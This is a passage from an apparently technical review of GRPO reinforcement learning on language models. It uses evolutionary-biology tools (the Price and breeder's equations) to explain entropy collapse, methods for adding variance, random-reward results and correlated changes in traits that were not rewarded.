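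The rich-get-richer effect can lower pass@k on problems where the dominant method fails. If the mix of methods in the last row of the table carried over to a problem that only a diagram solves, the success rate would be 1.1% instead of 10%, and pass@64 would fall from nearly 100% to about 50%.

Low entropy explains only part of the decline in pass@k. Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's sampling temperature, which spreads probability more evenly over tokens, until its entropy matched the base model's. Pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's at large k. Average token entropy can also stay high after a policy has lost whole methods, because the policy may vary its wording while always following the same plan.

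### When collapse does harm

If someone needs only one answer to a familiar kind of problem, a policy that concentrates on a few outputs may simply have finished learning. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) compared several training methods on models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. One method, GTPO, reduced entropy almost to zero early in training, yet its models scored 61.0% and 71.0% respectively on MATH500. The best 7-billion-parameter model scored 77.2%, but keeping more entropy did not consistently improve accuracy.

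Lower variance can hurt performance when users draw many answers. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, final entropy was 0.024 after training on 616 similar problems, compared with 0.118 after training on about 17,000 varied ones. Training on the similar problems gave slightly higher average accuracy on the mathematics benchmarks (45.1% compared with 44.1%) but lower pass@64 (69.6% compared with 74.4%). The same paper found that GRPO made models more confident in both right and wrong answers and narrowed the gap between them, especially when entropy fell furthest, which makes a model's confidence a poorer guide to which answers to trust.

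Concentration also does harm if conditions change. Lochab and colleagues consider a change that makes some correct answers stop working, when it can't be predicted which ones. They prove that spreading probability evenly over all correct answers gives the highest success rate in the worst case.

The most damaging collapse happens when the policy fails everywhere, leaving no variance in reward. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, a 7-billion-parameter model was trained with a method designed to preserve entropy, and its accuracy on MATH500 fell from 60.8% at step 3,600 to 0.2% at step 4,000. Its completions ran to the token limit, and the share with a final answer in the required format dropped from 95.2% to 1.0%. Almost every completion failed, so most updates had no reward variance, and accuracy stayed near zero for the rest of the run.

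## Adding variance on purpose

When every completion to a prompt earns the same reward, or the policy has stopped producing a useful method, GRPO has little to select. Developers respond by adding variance: they make the completions more varied, spread out the rewards for the same completions, or vary the model's weights.

The Price equation gives a test for all three. Added variance improves the answers only if the new differences covary with true reward and the update can retain them, so that the better completions stay more likely in ordinary sampling; otherwise it produces drift.

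If a developer adds a bonus b to the true reward R, the earlier formula for improvement in true reward with raw rewards becomes

Cov(R + b, R) = Var(R) + Cov(b, R)

A bonus unrelated to R raises the variance of the training reward but leaves this rate unchanged. If the program also divides by the standard deviation, the bonus slows improvement. At a success rate of 50%, adding unrelated noise with the same variance as the reward lowers the rate from 0.50 to 0.35.

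### More varied outputs

Raising the sampling temperature makes unlikely tokens more likely. If one token has a probability of 1% and the only alternative has 99%, a temperature of 2 raises the first to 9%. Mistakes also become more likely at every token, so UEC-RL, a method from Wang and colleagues, raises the temperature only when every completion in a normal group fails. It then draws a larger group and keeps only the completions with positive advantages. It also stores successful completions and trains on them again at intervals, because a single update does little to raise the probability of an answer that the policy rarely produces.

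UEC-RL therefore addresses both parts of the test, because the checker picks out the useful part of the added variance and the repeated training helps the policy retain it. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 53.6% on seven text benchmarks after UEC-RL and 50.3% after GRPO. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 46.6% after UEC-RL and 45.2% after GRPO. Some of the gain may come from the extra completions that UEC-RL draws for hard prompts, not from the temperature.

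An *entropy bonus* adds the policy's entropy, times a small constant, to the training objective. In effect, it rewards each completion in proportion to −log π(y), which is larger for rarer completions, whether or not they are correct. The bonus helps only while rare answers tend to be better than common ones. In the earlier example with algebra and a diagram, the covariance between −log π and correctness starts at +0.13 because the most common answer is wrong. By the time the success rate reaches 90%, the wrong answer has become rare too, so the covariance is −0.17 and the bonus helps preserve both the diagram and the wrong answer.

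DAPO introduced another method, *asymmetric clipping*. With the usual threshold of 0.2, the incentive to raise a token's probability ends at 1.2 times its old value. A token at 50% can gain 10 percentage points before reaching that limit, but a token at 1% can gain only 0.2. Asymmetric clipping raises the upper threshold and keeps the lower one the same, so the probabilities of rare tokens in good completions can increase more.

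Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, derive how each clipping threshold affects entropy. In a pretrained model, a few tokens hold most of the probability at each position, and the tokens that cross a threshold tend to be rare. The upper threshold limits how much their probability can rise, which lowers entropy, while the lower threshold limits how much it can fall, which raises entropy. They report that tuning the two thresholds prevented entropy collapse and improved pass@k in training on mathematics.

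### Rewarding novelty: EVOL-RL

A program can also reward completions directly for differing from the rest of their group. *Evolving Language Models without Labels* (Zhou, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes EVOL-RL, which does this for problems without known answers. EVOL-RL builds on TTRL, which treats the most common final answer in a group as correct and rewards agreement with it. TTRL can raise accuracy on a single attempt, but it also strengthens the answers the model already tends to give, including wrong ones.

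EVOL-RL keeps the majority vote and adds a measure of novelty. An embedding model turns each completion's reasoning into a list of numbers, so that the program can compute how similar two completions are. The novelty of a completion is

u = 1 − (s̄ + m)/2

where s̄ is its average similarity to completions on the same side of the vote and m is its highest similarity to any other completion. The program rescales novelty to run from 0 to 1 within the majority, and separately within the minority. Calling the result ũ, the rewards are

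- 0.5 + 0.5ũ for a completion that agrees with the majority
- −1 + 0.5ũ for one that disagrees
- −1 for one without a valid answer.

The most novel minority completion gets −0.5, which is still below the least novel majority completion, at 0.5. EVOL-RL also uses an entropy bonus and asymmetric clipping.

Zhou, Liang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on two sets of problems without answers and tested it on AIME 2025, which was in neither set. They also removed the components one at a time. Each cell gives pass@1, then pass@16.

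| Version | Trained on MATH-500 | Trained on AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5.5% / 30.0% | 5.5% / 30.0% |
| TTRL | 7.2% / 29.9% | 4.6% / 18.5% |
| EVOL-RL | 16.1% / 41.9% | 17.1% / 42.0% |
| Without the novelty reward | 11.1% / 34.8% | 15.9% / 37.4% |
| Without asymmetric clipping | 11.4% / 31.3% | 8.1% / 31.1% |
| Without the entropy bonus | 14.7% / 34.3% | 6.6% / 27.8% |
| Without the bonus or asymmetric clipping | 12.5% / 37.4% | 9.2% / 32.2% |

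The full method did best in both columns, but the contributions of its parts are hard to separate. After training on AIME 2024, removing only the entropy bonus hurt performance more than removing both the bonus and asymmetric clipping. AIME 2025 has 30 problems, so a difference of about three points in pass@16 is one problem.

Novelty can covary with true reward because the majority answer is sometimes wrong. When it is, novelty reduces the penalty on correct completions, which are in the minority. Zhou, Liang and colleagues found that EVOL-RL preserved correct alternatives better than TTRL in such cases. They also prove that if correctness is known and the weight on diversity is small enough, the best policy gives only correct answers but uses every correct method.

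However, the rescaling has the same weakness as dividing by the standard deviation. If all the completions in a group agree, novelty alone determines the advantages, and a completion that differs only in wording can gain as much as one that uses a different method.

### More varied rewards for the same outputs

Yang and colleagues leave the completions alone and spread their rewards apart, in response to the finding that low reward variance slows training. For n completions sorted from best to worst, with probabilities p_i and rewards r_i, they choose new rewards z_i that maximize

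Σ p_i z_i²

The new rewards must stay within the original limits, keep the same weighted mean and preserve the order. Because the mean is fixed, maximizing the sum of squares maximizes the variance. The solution gives the top completions the highest possible reward and the bottom ones the lowest. Any completions in between form a single block that shares one intermediate reward. The algorithm finds the solution quickly by checking only solutions of this form.

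Suppose four equally likely completions have rewards of 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The new rewards are 1, 1, 0.2 and 0. Their mean is still 0.55, but the variance rises from 0.033 to 0.208.

If the original rewards measure true quality exactly, the effect depends on whether the program divides by the standard deviation. Without the division, and with the natural gradient, the covariance between training reward and true reward rises from 0.033 to 0.073, so true reward improves more than twice as fast. With the division, only the correlation between the two matters. It falls from 1 to 0.88 because the new rewards no longer distinguish the two best completions, so improvement is about 12% slower. Yang and colleagues report that the method made GRPO training significantly more efficient. The cause may be a better match between the new rewards and true quality rather than the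 greater variance.

A right-or-wrong reward already has the greatest variance possible for its mean, so the method leaves it unchanged. But it can separate ties among intermediate rewards. If four equally likely completions all score 0.5, the problem as stated has the solution 1, 1, 0 and 0, and the order of the tied completions decides which two receive 1. This amounts to random tie-breaking. It gives a group with identical rewards the largest possible reward variance, but the added differences are unrelated to quality.

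*Finer-grained scores* add useful variance if they distinguish better failures from worse ones. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, trained models on generated arithmetic problems whose answers often had many decimal places. Exact matches were so rare that right-or-wrong rewards made training unstable. They instead scored an answer a against the correct value c by

r = 1 − 0.5 min(|a − c|, 1) − 0.5 min(|a − c|/|c|, 1)

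with a small constant in the denominator to avoid division by zero. If the correct value is about 8,586, an answer of 8,500 earns 0.495, an answer of 4,293 earns 0.25, and an answer of 0 earns nothing. All three would have earned zero under exact matching. With this reward, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily and passed the best score the original model achieved in 16 attempts.

### More varied weights

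*Evolution strategies* vary the model itself. The program makes N copies of the model and adds different random noise, ε_i, to the weights of each. Each copy answers the prompts, and the program standardizes the copies' rewards to give z_i, much as GRPO does within a group. It then moves the original weights θ towards the noise that did well and away from the noise that did badly:

θ′ = θ + (α/N) Σ z_i ε_i

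where α sets the step size. The program needs no gradients, which saves memory.

Ba and colleagues derive a familiar condition for when this variation helps. Suppose copy i has success rate p_i, and a mixture of the copies draws on copy i with weight w_i, where the weights sum to one. The mixture's success rate exceeds the plain average by

N Cov(w_i, p_i)

Since N w_i is a relative fitness, this is the Robertson–Price identity again. But the update combines the successful copies' noise into one new model instead of keeping the copies, so the gain carries over only if that model behaves enough like the mixture. Ba and colleagues state this as a separate condition in their proof that an update can raise pass@k.

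Ba and colleagues used 32 noise directions for evolution strategies and groups of eight for GRPO, so the two methods used about the same amount of computation. They trained the first three models in the table on grade-school mathematics and averaged the results over six tasks. They trained the fourth on harder problems and averaged the results over four mathematics benchmarks. Each cell shows pass@1 followed by pass@32.

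| Model | Before training | GRPO | Evolution strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41.0% / 80.2% | 42.9% / 79.9% | 41.5% / 80.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 44.1% / 78.6% | 47.1% / 77.0% | 45.9% / 80.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.1% / 83.0% | 61.0% / 81.5% | 59.6% / 83.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 47.7% / 77.4% | 52.9% / 78.0% | 49.9% / 78.9% |

GRPO gained more on single attempts (pass@1), while evolution strategies did better over 32 attempts (pass@32). Evolution strategies' advantage over the untrained model at pass@32 was less than two points in every case, so they mostly preserved coverage that GRPO lost. Training the fourth model with evolution strategies for the first half and GRPO for the second gave 52.3% on pass@1, close to the better method alone, and 79.2% on pass@32, slightly above both.

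Much of the movement in the weights appears to be drift. Evolution strategies moved the weights 41 to 44 times as far as GRPO did. Each update used only 32 random directions among more than a billion weights, so nearly all of it must be at right angles to the gradient. Ba and colleagues could undo most of the smaller weight changes before performance on the training task clearly fell. Small random changes in irrelevant directions also seem to do little harm. General abilities mostly survived, although results varied between tasks.

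### Random rewards: what selection predicts

Random rewards are the extreme case, because they add reward variance unrelated to any property of the completions. If a coin toss sets each completion's reward to 1 or 0, every completion has the same expected advantage, which must be zero because the advantages in a group sum to zero. The average of η Cov(A, s) over the coin tosses is therefore zero for every trait, including correctness, length and the use of code.

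It makes no difference if most of the completions are correct. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Spurious Rewards* that most of the rewarded completions and most of the penalized ones would then be correct.

Individual updates can still be large. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Exploration vs Exploitation* that in groups of 16 the average size of an advantage is 0.97, and that groups in which every advantage is zero almost never occur. To first order in the learning rate, and before clipping, the model should drift strongly but in no preferred direction. Separate runs should end up in different places, with their average near the starting point.

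### Random rewards: what Qwen did

Shao and colleagues tested random rewards by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO for 300 steps. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 49.4% by 21.4 percentage points. Rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1 points, and rewarding only answers that matched a known wrong answer raised it by 24.1. Random rewards also raised accuracy when each completion had a 70%, 30% or 0.1% chance of a reward, though at different speeds. A chance of zero changed nothing, as expected, because every completion in a group got the same reward and so had an advantage of zero.

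The share of answers containing Python code rose along with accuracy, from 65.0% before training to 95.6% after training with random rewards. The model had no means of running the code, so it wrote out a predicted result. Before training, 60.9% of its answers with code were correct, compared with 28.0% of those without. If both rates had stayed the same, the increased use of code would have raised accuracy by about 10 points, nearly half the observed gain.

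That estimate could be misleading if the model used code mainly on easier problems, but Shao and colleagues also changed the use of code directly. Making the untrained model start each answer with a sentence about using Python raised its accuracy from 49.4% to 64.4%. The same sentence lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%. Code therefore seems to cause part of Qwen's improvement, but it doesn't help models in general.

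In tests by Shao and colleagues, random rewards almost never helped models outside the Qwen family. The Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse. Even for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, rewards other than the correct one changed accuracy by only −0.4 to +4.5 points on AIME 2025, whose problems are newer than the models' training data.

### Clipping and contamination

Shao and colleagues attribute the improvement to clipping. The coin is fair, but clipping can remove updates in one direction and leave those in the other. Once a token's probability rises above the upper threshold, clipping blocks further increases but still allows decreases, so the average update lowers it. Below the lower threshold, the average update raises it.

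For a token that starts at a probability of 50%, the usual thresholds are 40% and 60%, and clipping pulls the probability back from either side. For a token that starts at 85%, the upper threshold is 102%, which no probability can reach, so clipping can only push the probability up. Clipping therefore favours tokens that were already very likely, and the reweighting ratio comes to covary with the model's earlier tendencies. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, one of those tendencies was writing code, which happened to covary with correctness.

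To test this, Shao and colleagues removed the effect of clipping in three ways, including taking only one update per batch so that no token could cross a threshold. None of these versions reliably improved performance in 650 steps. Results varied greatly between random seeds, and some runs improved by chance, as expected from drift. In the February 2026 revision of the paper, Shao and colleagues describe the clipping bias as their explanation and add that large gains on Qwen models can occur without reflecting "genuine capability improvements".

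Wu and colleagues instead suggest that Qwen had already seen the test problems. When they gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On the newer LiveMathBench benchmark, neither model completed any problem. Much of Qwen's gain on MATH-500 also disappeared when they compared the trained model with the original under a better prompt format, so part of the gain came from learning to handle the format.

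They then trained on the generated arithmetic problems, which Qwen could not have memorized. Correct rewards steadily improved performance, while random rewards changed it unstably, with no reliable gain. Rewarding wrong answers instead of right ones made performance collapse.

The clipping and contamination explanations are compatible. Wu and colleagues use the clipping bias to explain how random rewards could bring out memorized answers, since a model gives high probability to text it has memorized. The disagreement is mainly about whether training strengthened the model's existing use of code or its existing memory of the answers. The arithmetic test doesn't settle this completely, because its problems also differ from MATH-500 in style and difficulty, and code may help less on them.

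### Later tests

Chen and colleagues challenge both explanations. Using similar settings, they repeatedly trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards, both with and without clipping. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens. Runs without clipping often improved on MATH-500, while runs with clipping sometimes declined, which is roughly the opposite of what Shao and colleagues found.

They also calculate that the ordinary part of the update is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. This argument is weaker than it looks, because the ordinary part averages zero. Its accumulated effect grows only with the square root of the number of steps, while the effect of a consistent correction would grow in direct proportion to the number of steps. A consistent correction one-seventeenth the size would have an equal effect after about 300 steps, the length of the original experiment.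 The runs without clipping are better evidence, because they show that clipping isn't necessary for an improvement.

Entropy fell with clipping and rose without it. Accuracy improved in some runs of each kind, so falling entropy cannot fully explain the improvement either.

Random rewards also helped a model outside the Qwen family, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which is a Llama model trained on the outputs of a stronger reasoning model. Without clipping, its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, but its gradients exploded at around step 150 and its accuracy fell sharply. With clipping, it improved without this collapse. This weakens the claim that only Qwen models benefit, but it doesn't rule out contamination, because Chen and colleagues say there are signs that both the base model and the teacher of this Llama model were exposed to MATH-500 in training. The smaller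 Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not make similar gains, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy fluctuated without a clear gain when its training problems came from past AIME competitions.

Chen and colleagues propose that stronger models benefit from random rewards because those rewards do them less damage. They define damage as the advantage that correct completions lose when random rewards replace correct ones. If n of G completions are correct, the expected damage is n(G − n)/G, which shrinks as n approaches G. But before division by the standard deviation, this equals the total advantage that the correct completions would have received from correct rewards, so their expected advantage under random rewards is zero in both strong and weak models. The formula can explain why accuracy fluctuates less in strong models, but not why it rises.

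An average improvement without clipping would therefore need another cause. The covariance formula omits the optimiser and effects proportional to the square of the learning rate, and either could contribute. A few lucky runs could also make the average appear to improve. Chen and colleagues mention experiments by Oertell and colleagues in which random rewards did not consistently improve reasoning and sometimes made it worse.

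*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, leaves the question open because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models. Random rewards are a useful control for testing a new way to add variance. If they raise a benchmark score almost as much as the new method does, the score is poor evidence that the added variance covaried with true reward.

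## From selection to lasting change: heritability and correlated response

Selective breeding, like a policy update, may or may not retain the useful part of added variance. The tallest plant in a bed may be tall because of its genes or because it grew in a sunny spot, and its offspring inherit only the genes.

### The breeder's equation

The *breeder's equation* predicts how much of a selected difference lasts:

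R = h² S

The *selection differential*, S, is the mean of the chosen parents minus the mean of the whole population. The *response*, R, is the mean of their offspring minus that same population mean. *Heritability*, h², is the fraction of S that passes to the offspring, so R = h²S. In the bean bed, the population averaged 55 cm and the chosen parents 65 cm, so S was 10 cm. If height has a heritability of 0.4, R is 4 cm and the next generation will average 59 cm.

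Heritability (h²) is also the variance of breeding values divided by the variance of height, where a plant's *breeding value* is the part of its height that it can pass on to its offspring. The equation assumes that offspring height rises in a straight line with parental height and that the breeder has accounted for selection on correlated traits. *Short-term Changes in the Mean* warns that if the breeder has not accounted for this selection, the response can even go in the opposite direction.

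### Several traits at once

Russell Lande's version of the equation covers several traits together:

R = Gβ

R now lists the change in each trait's mean. The *selection gradient*, β, is the list of fitness slopes that Frank calls the force. The *genetic covariance matrix*, G, holds the variances and covariances of the traits' breeding values, the part of each trait that parents transmit, whereas Frank's matrix holds the covariances of the traits as measured.

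Suppose a breeder selects bean plants for height alone. Height has a variance of 125, of which 50 is genetic, and the weight of 100 beans has a variance of 25, of which 12.5 is genetic. Taller plants tend to have heavier beans (a covariance of +15) because good soil improves both. But the genes that increase height tend to make the beans lighter (a genetic covariance of −10).

| | Height | Weight of 100 beans |
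|---|---|---|
| Difference in the chosen parents, S | +10 cm | +1.2 g |
| Selection gradient, β | 0.08 per cm | 0 |
| Difference in the offspring, R | +4 cm | −0.8 g |

The gradient for height is 10/125 = 0.08. Multiplying it by the genetic variance in height gives a rise of 4 cm in height, and multiplying it by the genetic covariance between height and bean weight gives a fall of 0.8 g in bean weight. The offspring therefore have lighter beans than average, even though the chosen parents have heavier ones.

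The fall in bean weight is a *correlated response*. When selection acts on trait 1 alone, the standard formula for the correlated response in trait 2 is

CR₂ = i h₁ h₂ r σ₂

where i is the selection differential of trait 1 in standard deviations, h₁ and h₂ are the square roots of the heritabilities, r is the genetic correlation and σ₂ is the standard deviation of trait 2. Here that is 0.894 × 0.632 × 0.707 × (−0.4) × 5 = −0.8 g.

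This breeder knows that only height mattered. A biologist studying wild plants would see that the survivors were taller and had heavier beans, and would have to work out which trait selection favoured. Lande and Arnold showed how in 1983. Their method regresses relative fitness on all the traits together, which means calculating β = P⁻¹S, where P is the covariance matrix of the traits as measured. For the beans, the slope is 0.08 for height and exactly zero for bean weight, so all the selection on bean weight was indirect. As in Frank's version, the slopes are misleading if the regression leaves out a trait that affects fitness.

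### One update changes many traits

For a network, calculus gives the lasting effect of an update directly. Let θ be the network's weights, T the trait level, and ∇T the list of slopes showing how fast T changes with each weight. For a small change in the weights, ΔT ≈ ∇T · Δθ. Plain gradient training sets Δθ = ηg, where g is the reward-driven update, so

ΔT ≈ η ∇T · g

The dot is an inner product, which multiplies the two lists weight by weight and adds the results. The trait rises if the weight changes that raise reward also tend to raise the trait.

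The trait and the reward need not occur on the same prompts. Both ∇T and g are averages of ∇log π over completions, so multiplying them out gives

ΔT ≈ η × average of (s(y) − s̄) A(y′) K(y, y′)

Here y is a completion to a prompt used for measuring the trait, s̄ is the average trait score on that prompt, and y′ is a training completion with advantage A(y′). K is the inner product of ∇log π for the two completions, the quantity Nguyen and colleagues used to measure interference between problems. K is usually nonzero between different prompts in a language model, though it would be zero if every answer to every prompt had its own logit.

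For example, suppose one weight, u, affects two kinds of prompt. The model solves mathematics problems with probability σ(u), where σ is the logistic function, and gives step-by-step replies to requests for advice with probability σ(u/2). At u = 0 both probabilities are 50%, and their slopes with respect to u are 0.25 and 0.125. One update on mathematics problems, with raw rewards and a learning rate of 0.4, raises the success rate by 0.4 × 0.25 × 0.25 = 2.5 percentage points. It also raises the probability of step-by-step advice by 0.4 × 0.125 × 0.25 = 1.25 points, although training included no requests for advice.

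Cattle breeders rely on a similar effect. Bulls give no milk, but a breeder can raise milk yields by using the brothers of the best cows as sires, because the brothers share some of those cows' genes. K acts somewhat like the relatedness between a cow and her brother.

### When the covariance has the wrong sign

Lin, Fang and Yan (2026) derive the same inner product in *Steepest Paths First* and note that it mirrors Lande's equation. They tested it on answer length, using the language model Qwen3-0.6B. Before training the model with GRPO, they calculated the covariance of log length with reward within prompts and the inner product of the two gradients. Where the table gives two covariances, they come from separate halves of the problems.

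| Task | Covariance of log length with reward | Forecast from the gradients | Observed mean length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, with the model's thinking mode switched off | −0.004 | Longer | 585 to 964 tokens by step 10 |
| Logic puzzles | −0.003, −0.006 | Longer | Grew to 3.2 times its initial value |
| Mathematics, answers limited to 32 tokens | −0.007, −0.006 | Shorter | 28.8 to 8.0 tokens by step 5 |

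Longer answers were less likely to be correct in all three cases, yet length rose in two of them. This happened because the ordinary gradient gives more influence to directions in the weights where a small step changes the policy a lot, while the covariance counts all directions equally. Suppose one direction contributes +0.001 to the covariance and another contributes −0.005, and the policy is ten times as sensitive to the first. The covariance is −0.004, but the response is proportional to 10 × 0.001 − 0.005 = +0.005.

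The forecast got three signs right, but only on one small model, so the evidence is limited. It also assumes plain gradient steps. When Lin and colleagues replayed the first real update on mathematics, including the optimiser and rounding, it shortened answers slightly overall. They argue that answers grew longer over many steps because updates along the most sensitive directions kept adding up, while the other updates pointed different ways from step to step.

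These results also show why heritability has no simple counterpart in GRPO. One candidate is the ratio of a trait's actual change to the change it would show if every completion had its own logit. In the earlier policy with a single adjustable parameter, that ratio was one for restating the question and one fifth for correctness. For length in the first two rows of the table, it would be negative, but heritability is a share of variance and can't be negative. The ratio for bean weight, −0.8/1.2, is also negative.

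*An Exact Form of the Breeder's Equation* (Heywood, 2005) splits the Price equation into the breeder's equation and four other terms. One is a "spurious response to selection", which arises when parents' fitness covaries with their offspring's trait in a way the parents' own traits don't predict. The growth in answer length resembles this term more than ordinary inheritance.

### Comparison with the genetic covariance matrix

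Suppose expected reward depended on the weights only through a list of trait levels, with a slope β_j for trait j. The chain rule would then give

ΔT_i ≈ η Σ_j (∇T_i · ∇T_j) β_j

This has the form of Lande's equation, with a table of inner products in place of G. *Geometric framework for biological evolution* (Vanchurin, 2026) supports part of this comparison. It expresses the covariance of two traits as their slopes with respect to the genotype, multiplied by the covariance of the genotypes, and compares genotypes to a network's trainable weights. *Direct From Darwin* (Grimmer, 2026) calls Lande's equation "literally gradient ascent". Treating the inner products as GRPO's version of G is still an interpretation, because a real reward seldom depends only on traits that someone has listed.

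The two matrices also have different origins. G describes differences among living plants, while a network in training has only one set of weights. The inner products in the network's matrix depend on the architecture, which determines which weights affect each trait, and on the optimiser, which can rescale every direction. Lin and colleagues calculated the effect of giving less weight to the most sensitive directions in the first update, as the natural gradient does. For the same overall change in the policy, predicted growth in log length fell by 85–87%, while 87–96% of the predicted accuracy gain remained.

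The prompt also affected which direction the policy was more sensitive to. When the prompt allowed long answers, the policy was eight times as sensitive to a direction that lengthened its reasoning as to one that controlled answer format. With the 32-token prompt, it was 60 times as sensitive to the format direction as to the reasoning direction.

A breeder can often use one estimate of G for several generations, until gene frequencies have shifted appreciably, but the network's inner products can change within a few updates. In the mathematics runs, reward clearly favoured the most sensitive direction at step 10. By step 20, Lin and colleagues could no longer detect this in any of the three, even though the policy had become more sensitive to that direction.

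### Three reasons an unrewarded trait rises

A trait may help earn reward, as checking a calculation does when it catches mistakes. It may occur in successful answers without contributing to their success, like restating the question in the eight-answer example. Or it may share weights with whatever produces success, like the step-by-step advice. A trait that helps earn reward will usually occur in successful answers too, so observing the answers can't distinguish these cases.

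In 1982, Malte Andersson cut the tails of some male long-tailed widowbirds, an African species, and glued the feathers onto others. The males with lengthened tails had more mating success. Because he changed only the tail, the experiment suggests that tail length contributes to fitness, at least through mating. Soubki and colleagues, however, use the bird to illustrate a trait that correlates with fitness without causing it. Their other example fits correlated response better. From 1959, the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev bred foxes only for tameness, and within a few generations they also had spotted coats and floppy ears.

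Two interventions on a language model would distinguish the three reasons. In the first, researchers force or suppress the trait while the model is writing, let the model finish, and compare success rates. In the second, they discard or reweight training completions until the trait is equally common among rewarded and unrewarded answers to each prompt, then train as usual.

| Why the trait rises | Forcing or suppressing it | Training on balanced completions |
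|---|---|---|
| It helps earn reward | Changes the success rate | Trait stops rising |
| It occurs in the same answers as success | No effect on success | Trait stops rising |
| It shares weights with what succeeds | No effect on success | Trait still rises |

Several reasons can apply at once, and forcing a trait can disrupt a model in other ways. By contrast, the toy policy of Soubki and colleagues has one logit per answer. In their runs the trait has no effect on reward, so it can change systematically only by occurring in the same answers as success.

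Lin and colleagues tried something close to the first intervention on length. Making the model less likely to stop writing mostly added text after its first final answer and didn't improve accuracy. Moving the weights along the most sensitive direction instead more than doubled how much the model wrote before committing to an answer, and accuracy rose by 11–12 percentage points. Working longer before answering therefore increases reward in this model, but length alone doesn't. The negative covariance could still arise if attempts that go wrong tend to be longer.

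Why an unwanted trait rises also affects how to reduce it. Soubki and colleagues suggest subtracting a penalty for the trait from the reward. If the trait helps earn reward, the penalty will probably reduce accuracy somewhat. If the trait rises only on prompts outside the training set, a penalty during training will have no effect, because the training completions don't differ in the trait.

### Luck that does not last

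The part of a plant's advantage that comes from soil or weather is not passed on to its offspring. Breeders reduce its influence on selection by comparing plants grown under similar conditions. The maize breeder Gardner divided his field into blocks and selected the best plants within each one. According to *Short-term Changes in the Mean*, yields rose by about 4% a year, whereas selecting single plants across the whole field had achieved very little. GRPO's group mean similarly stops an easy prompt from making all its completions look good.

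Rewards within a group still depend partly on luck. In Soubki and colleagues' runs with the toy policy, each answer has a fixed chance of earning a reward, and the program draws the reward afresh every time. Suppose half of a policy's answers have an 80% chance of success and half have a 40% chance. The mean reward is 0.6, so the rewarded answers exceed the mean by S = 0.4. If the policy gave those same answers again, they would earn 0.667 on average, a response of 0.067. Heritability, the response divided by S, is therefore one sixth, which is also the variance in the chance of success (0.04) divided by the variance in reward (0.24). With rewards like these, improvement depends on the variance in the chance of success, and the rest of the reward variance produces only drift.

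An inconsistent grader creates luck of this kind. An exact checker always gives the same text the same reward, but a model can still reach the right answer by luck. If it guesses correctly among four options, the update makes that guess more likely on that prompt, and the gain lasts. On new prompts, though, guessing still succeeds 25% of the time.

Consistent checker errors are different, because the model can learn them. Lin and colleagues ran GRPO treating the model's most common initial answer to each prompt as correct, which it was for 62.7% of the prompts. Accuracy on held-out problems rose by 20.0 percentage points by step 40, but the gain had shrunk to 16.9 points by step 100. Pass@32 was then 4.9 points below its level before training, as the model settled on wrong answers.

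They also measured how much of the reward signal different problems shared, which is perhaps the nearest thing to a heritability for new prompts. They divided the problems into eight sets, calculated a reward gradient g_i for each, and computed

Σ_{i≠j} g_i · g_j / |Σ_i g_i|²

This would be 87.5% if all eight gradients were identical, and about zero if they had nothing in common. It was 11–22% at step 10 and 1.5–3.6% at step 20. Accuracy on held-out problems kept rising afterwards, so even a small shared part can produce lasting gains. More answers were reaching the length limit by step 20, which may have weakened the signal.

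The changes that carry over to new prompts can be harmful. Lin and colleagues took a model trained on mathematics and kept only the part of the weight change in the six most sensitive directions. This raised accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, but tripled the length of answers and disrupted the format that GSM8K requires. Under strict scoring, accuracy on GSM8K fell by nearly half. The rest of the weight change raised it by 6.9 points.

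### How many directions training uses

If reward can change the weights in only a few directions, many traits have to change together. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, found signs of such a limit. They split the change that reinforcement learning made to each weight matrix into *rank-one* parts, each of which responds to one pattern in a layer's input and adds one pattern to its output. They kept only the largest part, scaled it to the size of the full change and added it to the original model.

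The resulting models recovered 99.17% of the trained models' performance on average, across models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Models trained by imitation needed many more parts. The 99.17% figure compares final accuracies, so it somewhat overstates how much of the improvement survives. If training raised accuracy from 50% to 75%, for example, keeping 99% of the final accuracy would preserve 97% of the gain.

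A nearly rank-one change suggests that updates from different prompts act through the same few patterns, which would make correlated responses common. Training may still have had other directions available. A large model has hundreds of weight matrices, each with its own pair of patterns, and Cai and colleagues identified the largest part of the change only after training.

Lin and colleagues chose their six directions before training and found that the change from training was less concentrated. Restoring only those directions reproduced 15.7 of the 26.4 percentage points gained in 40 steps. When they blocked the same six directions throughout training, the model still gained 15.6 points and wrote longer answers, so both changes can occur through other directions. Between steps 20 and 60, much of the change shared by separate runs lay outside the 128 largest parts of each matrix. Their model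 was far smaller than those of Cai and colleagues, which may explain some of the difference.

The most sensitive direction still affected several traits at once. Lin and colleagues found it from the untrained model's completions without rewards, although they took the step size from a trained model. Moving the weights one step along it raised accuracy on held-out problems by 13.8 points, made answers 4.2 times as long, and made words of reflection more likely. Random steps of the same size changed accuracy by only about one point. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the most sensitive direction mainly controlled answer format, and moving the weights along it toward shorter answers improved accuracy.

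## Experiments that track unrewarded traits

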